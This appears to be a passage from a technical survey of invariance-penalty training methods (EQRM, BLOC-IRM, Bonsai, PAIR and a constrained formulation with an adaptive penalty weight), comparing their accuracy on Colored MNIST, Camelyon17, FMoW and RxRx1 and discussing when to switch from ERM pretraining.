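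"Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization" proposes EQRM, which replaces the penalty weight with a probability α. EQRM estimates the distribution of risks across environments and minimises its α-quantile, the value that the risk in a new environment should stay below with probability α. If the distribution is normal, this quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with α. With many environments, α is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, but on Colored MNIST it ranged from $1-e^{-100}$ to $1-e^{-1000}$. These values correspond to multiples of about 14 to 45, and nobody could estimate such probabilities from two environments. EQRM also needed ERM pretraining as much as V-REx did, so using α did not solve the problem of when to switch from ERM.

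### Smaller batches and BLOC-IRM

Most experiments on Colored MNIST compute each update from all 50,000 training images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, argue that such large batches leave training stuck near poor solutions because the updates contain too little random variation. In their experiments, batches of about 1,000 images raised average accuracy across several test environments from 67.1% to 68.3% for IRMv1 and from 67.4% to 68.4% for V-REx. Small batches also did better than three techniques designed to improve large-batch training.

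The largest gain, from 65.4% to 68.4%, was for a version of IRMv1 that penalises the gradient with respect to the whole classifier instead of a single scale factor. This version looked clearly worse than the other methods with full batches, but the differences almost disappeared with small batches. Some published rankings of invariance penalties may therefore reflect the batch size.

Training with smaller batches still requires choosing when to raise the penalty weight λ, and a switch step copied from a full-batch run would come after far fewer passes through the data.

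Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also propose BLOC-IRM, which returns to the two-level form of the original IRM problem. The lower level fits classifiers to the environments, and the upper level learns the representation. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* used a similar arrangement but kept an ensemble with one classifier per environment. BLOC-IRM requires the classifiers to agree, which produces a single classifier. In tests on seven datasets, it outperformed the seven existing methods in nearly all settings. The agreement requirement determines what the classifiers must have in common, but it doesn't set the switch time, which is how long the representation should train before the requirement takes full effect.

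### Learning a rich set of features first

ERM pretraining has to last long enough for the network to learn shape, even though colour already predicts most of the labels. Zhang and colleagues designed an algorithm, Bonsai, that looks for further features deliberately. It has a discovery phase, which trains several separate networks, and a synthesis phase, which combines their features:

1. Train a network with ERM and stop when validation performance no longer improves.
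2. Divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network from scratch to minimise the higher of the average losses on the two groups.
4. If more rounds are needed, divide the examples again according to the new network's errors and train another network on all the groups so far.
5. Train one final network with a shared representation and a separate linear output for each earlier network, so that each output reproduces that network's predictions.

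Colored MNIST is almost ideal for this procedure. Suppose the first network uses only colour. It classifies 85% of the images correctly and 15% incorrectly, so colour always predicts the label correctly in the first group and never in the second. Shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both groups. A network that minimises the higher of the two groups' losses must therefore ignore colour and learn shape. The final network has to reproduce the predictions of both networks, so its representation contains both features before any invariance penalty is applied.

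Training with the penalty can then update either the whole network or only a linear classifier on a frozen representation. The table compares test accuracy in per cent for these options and for ERM pretraining.

| Method | ERM pretraining | Bonsai, trainable | Bonsai, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |
| V-REx | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
| IGA | 50.7 ± 4.2 | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |
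| ERM | 27.3 ± 0.4 | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

For IRMv1 and V-REx, the gain over well-tuned pretraining is at most a point. The main benefit is that the result no longer depends on finding the right pretraining length. IGA gains far more, since pretraining had not helped it at all. ERM still relies more on colour when both features are available, and its low scores show that the penalty is still necessary on this task.

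Rich features can also help when shape predicts the label better than colour. In a version of Colored MNIST with this property, V-REx on frozen Bonsai features scored 84.0% and IRMv1 80.3%. A method designed to always learn the second-easiest feature scored 70.9% on the standard task but 51.0% on this one.

### Why freezing the features helps

The case for freezing the representation comes from the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues started networks at the correct solution and the penalties failed to keep them there. Freezing prevents some of this drift because the classifier cannot change the features, though it can still give more weight to colour. The classifier also has far too few parameters to memorise 50,000 images, so freezing largely removes memorisation, the main cause of failure after a late switch.

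The optimiser may have caused part of the drift. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with SGD, because Adam takes relatively large steps even when the gradients stay very small. On one of the three versions of Colored MNIST they used, IRMv1 still moved away from the correct solution, but V-REx did not.

A simple calculation agrees with the V-REx result. If only the colour logit of the shape-only model can change, the V-REx loss at λ = 100,000 is lowest when that logit is about 0.0009, which is too small to affect any prediction, so the penalty is strong enough to hold this model in place. But the penalty's gradient is zero when the risks are equal, so Adam's first update depends only on the risk and moves every parameter by about the learning rate in the direction that increases reliance on colour. SGD takes a much smaller step, which the penalty can then correct.

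Bonsai replaces the pretraining length with three new settings: the number of discovery rounds, the length of each round and the strength of regularisation during synthesis. On Colored MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used discovery rounds of 50 and 500 epochs, which gave the highest validation accuracy in each round. Being able to choose round lengths by validation accuracy is an important advantage over a switch time. It is possible because each discovery round is meant to predict the training data well, and validation on the training environments measures how well it does so.

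The stopping point still depended on the test environment. When the representation could change, the search for a stopping point covered only the first 48 epochs for IRMv1 and V-REx, which suggests that the model soon loses good features if training continues. When the representation was frozen, the search extended to 480 epochs for V-REx and 3,000 for IRMv1.

On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, using frozen features made more difference than the choice of penalty. The table gives test accuracy with settings that Zhang and colleagues tuned on held-out images from the training hospitals.

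| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM pretraining, trainable | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 69.1 ± 8.1 |
| ERM pretraining, frozen | not applicable | 69.6 ± 10.5 | 69.6 ± 10.5 |
| Two Bonsai rounds, trainable | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Two Bonsai rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |
| Three Bonsai rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.5 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |

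Freezing ordinary ERM features hardly helped, so the improvement depends on the features Bonsai finds. With those features, ERM does as well as either penalty, so in this case it may be best not to raise λ at all.

The number of rounds still matters, since adding a third lowered accuracy by about five points. The third network scored 61.8% on its own, compared with 73.2% for the second, and the final network had to reproduce its weaker predictions too. Stronger regularisation during synthesis also lowered accuracy, to about 75%, and made it much more variable. The regularisation strength is easier to check, because raising it made the final network reproduce the earlier networks' predictions less accurately even on the training data.

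Another way to preserve features is to also train them for a second purpose. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an encoder for tables of data, such as industrial records, to reconstruct its input and predict the label, while penalising differences in risk between groups of training examples. They form the groups by clustering and merge any that are too small. They do this to generate useful synthetic data, not to solve the timing problem. But reconstruction error rises if the encoder discards information about its input, so this kind of training might make a strong early penalty less harmful.

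### Adjusting the weights at each step with PAIR

PAIR, a method by Chen and colleagues, recalculates the balance between risk and penalty at every update instead of keeping λ fixed throughout the second phase. It searches for a Pareto-optimal model, one where no loss can fall without another rising. Minimising a weighted sum with fixed weights can miss some of these models, no matter which weights one chooses.

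PAIR uses three losses: the ordinary risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty. Using both penalties removes the zero-penalty model that uses colour in the example from Kamath and colleagues. With squared-error loss, a model $f$ with zero IRMv1 penalty has a risk of:

$$R^e(f)=\tfrac12\left(1-\mathbb{E}\left[f(X^e)^2\right]\right)$$

Equal risks therefore require the average squared output to be the same in every environment. In the two-feature problem, the output is $u$ when shape and colour agree and $v$ when they disagree. The frequency of agreement varies between environments, so $u^2$ must equal $v^2$. If $u=-v$, the model uses only colour and cannot have zero IRMv1 penalty in both environments unless it is constant. This leaves only the constant model and the invariant one.

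The user gives each loss a preference $p_i$, and PAIR aims for a model where the products $p_iL_i$ are equal. After an ERM phase, each update has four steps:

1. Calculate the three losses and their gradients.
2. Find the loss with the largest product $p_iL_i$, which is the furthest out of balance.
3. Choose non-negative weights that add up to 1, so that the combined gradient moves the products towards equality without raising the loss from step 2.
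4. Update the network with the combined gradient.

The usual preferences are 1 for the risk, $10^{10}$ for the IRMv1 penalty and $10^{12}$ for the V-REx penalty. For the colour-only model on Colored MNIST, multiplying each value by its preference gives about 0.42, 150 million and 7.5 billion. The V-REx product is the largest, so the update must not raise that penalty. Making the products exactly equal at a risk of 0.56 would require a V-REx penalty below $10^{-12}$, which is unrealistic with noisy data. In practice, these preferences make the solver prioritise reducing the penalties.

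PAIR scored 69.2% on standard Colored MNIST and 83.7% on the version with less label noise. V-REx scored 68.6% and 82.9%, so PAIR's lead is within the spread of the runs. PAIR's lead of almost seven points over IRMv1 on the second task is more convincing. PAIR also did better than a fixed-weight combination of the two penalties, even after a search over many pairs of weights.

The advantage is clearer on larger datasets, where a full search takes a lot of compute. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, nine pairs of fixed weights gave worst-region accuracies between 13.1% and 34.4%, while PAIR reached 35.5%. PAIR therefore beat the best fixed pair by only about one point, but the worst by about 22. On RxRx1, a set of cell images, PAIR scored 28.8% and IRMv1 scored 8.2%. Adaptive weights cannot explain much of that difference, because the fixed-weight combination scored 28.7% and ERM scored 29.9%.

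PAIR makes λ easier to choose, but training still switches from ERM pretraining to a second phase, so Chen and colleagues had to search over pretraining lengths. They showed that accuracy stays high over a wide range of preferences, but they kept pretraining fixed at 150 epochs in that test. The solver starts adjusting the weights only after pretraining ends, so it cannot correct pretraining that was too long or too short.

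### Raising λ while the penalty is too large

A constrained version of the problem could also determine when λ begins to rise. Instead of choosing λ, the user chooses a tolerance ε for the penalty $P$:

$$\min_\theta R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta)\le\varepsilon$$

Chen and colleagues mention this form in an appendix as a close relative of their own, with a separate tolerance for each penalty. A standard way to solve such problems is to treat λ as a second variable. Training lowers the loss with respect to the network's parameters and then adjusts λ:

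$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\left[R(\theta)+\lambda P(\theta)\right],\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\kappa\,(P(\theta)-\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate and κ sets how quickly λ changes. When the penalty exceeds the tolerance, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and it falls when the penalty is below the tolerance.

A small example shows how this works for V-REx on Colored MNIST. Fix the shape logit at 1.10, its value in the shape-only model, and train only the colour logit. Let ε = 0.001, which allows the risks of the two environments to differ by about 0.063, and let κ = 10,000. If the colour logit reaches its best value after each change in λ, the first few rounds are:

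| Round | λ | Colour logit | Penalty | Change in λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.0047 | +36.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 36.9 | 0.94 | 0.0013 | +2.8 | 75% |
| 2 | 39.6 | 0.91 | 0.0012 | +2.0 | 75% |
| 3 | 41.6 | 0.89 | 0.00115 | +1.5 | 75% |
| Limit | 48 | 0.83 | 0.0010 | 0 | 75% |

Test accuracy reaches 75% as soon as the colour logit falls below the shape logit, because shape then determines every prediction. Colour still affects the model's confidence, which raises its test risk to about 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the shape-only model. A smaller tolerance would narrow this gap but require a larger λ.

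The tolerance is easier to interpret than a weight of 91,257. The method also begins with ERM automatically, because a network that has learned nothing has almost no penalty, so λ stays at zero. But the penalty exceeds the tolerance once the network has learned colour, which usually happens before it has learned much about shape. The speed κ then implicitly sets when training switches from ERM to enforcing the penalty.

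For example, the colour-only model's penalty of 0.0075 exceeds the tolerance by 0.0065. If λ changes after every update, it reaches 37, the value at which V-REx begins to favour the shape-only model, after about 100 updates with κ = 57 and about 10 with κ = 570. The user would have to choose a κ that raises λ slowly enough for the network to learn shape but quickly enough to take effect before the network memorises the images.

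Memorisation can also satisfy the constraint without making the model invariant. In the earlier model of a colour-based network that memorises its exceptions, the penalty falls below 0.001 once the network has memorised about 83% of them. The rule then lowers λ even though the network still relies on colour. Measuring the penalty on held-out images would reveal this reliance, and λ would keep rising. But λ would still multiply the training penalty, which would be close to zero, so the network might hardly change.

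Small batches complicate the choice of tolerance. For the shape-only model, random differences between batches of 256 images per environment produce an average V-REx penalty of 0.00044, almost half the tolerance in the example. Multiplying gradients from two independent batches corrects a similar bias in the IRMv1 penalty, but sometimes gives a negative estimate. PAIR's solver cannot use negative values, so Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant or rescaling them. The update for λ needs no such adjustment, because a negative estimate lowers λ a little and the errors average out over many updates, as long as λ stays above zero.
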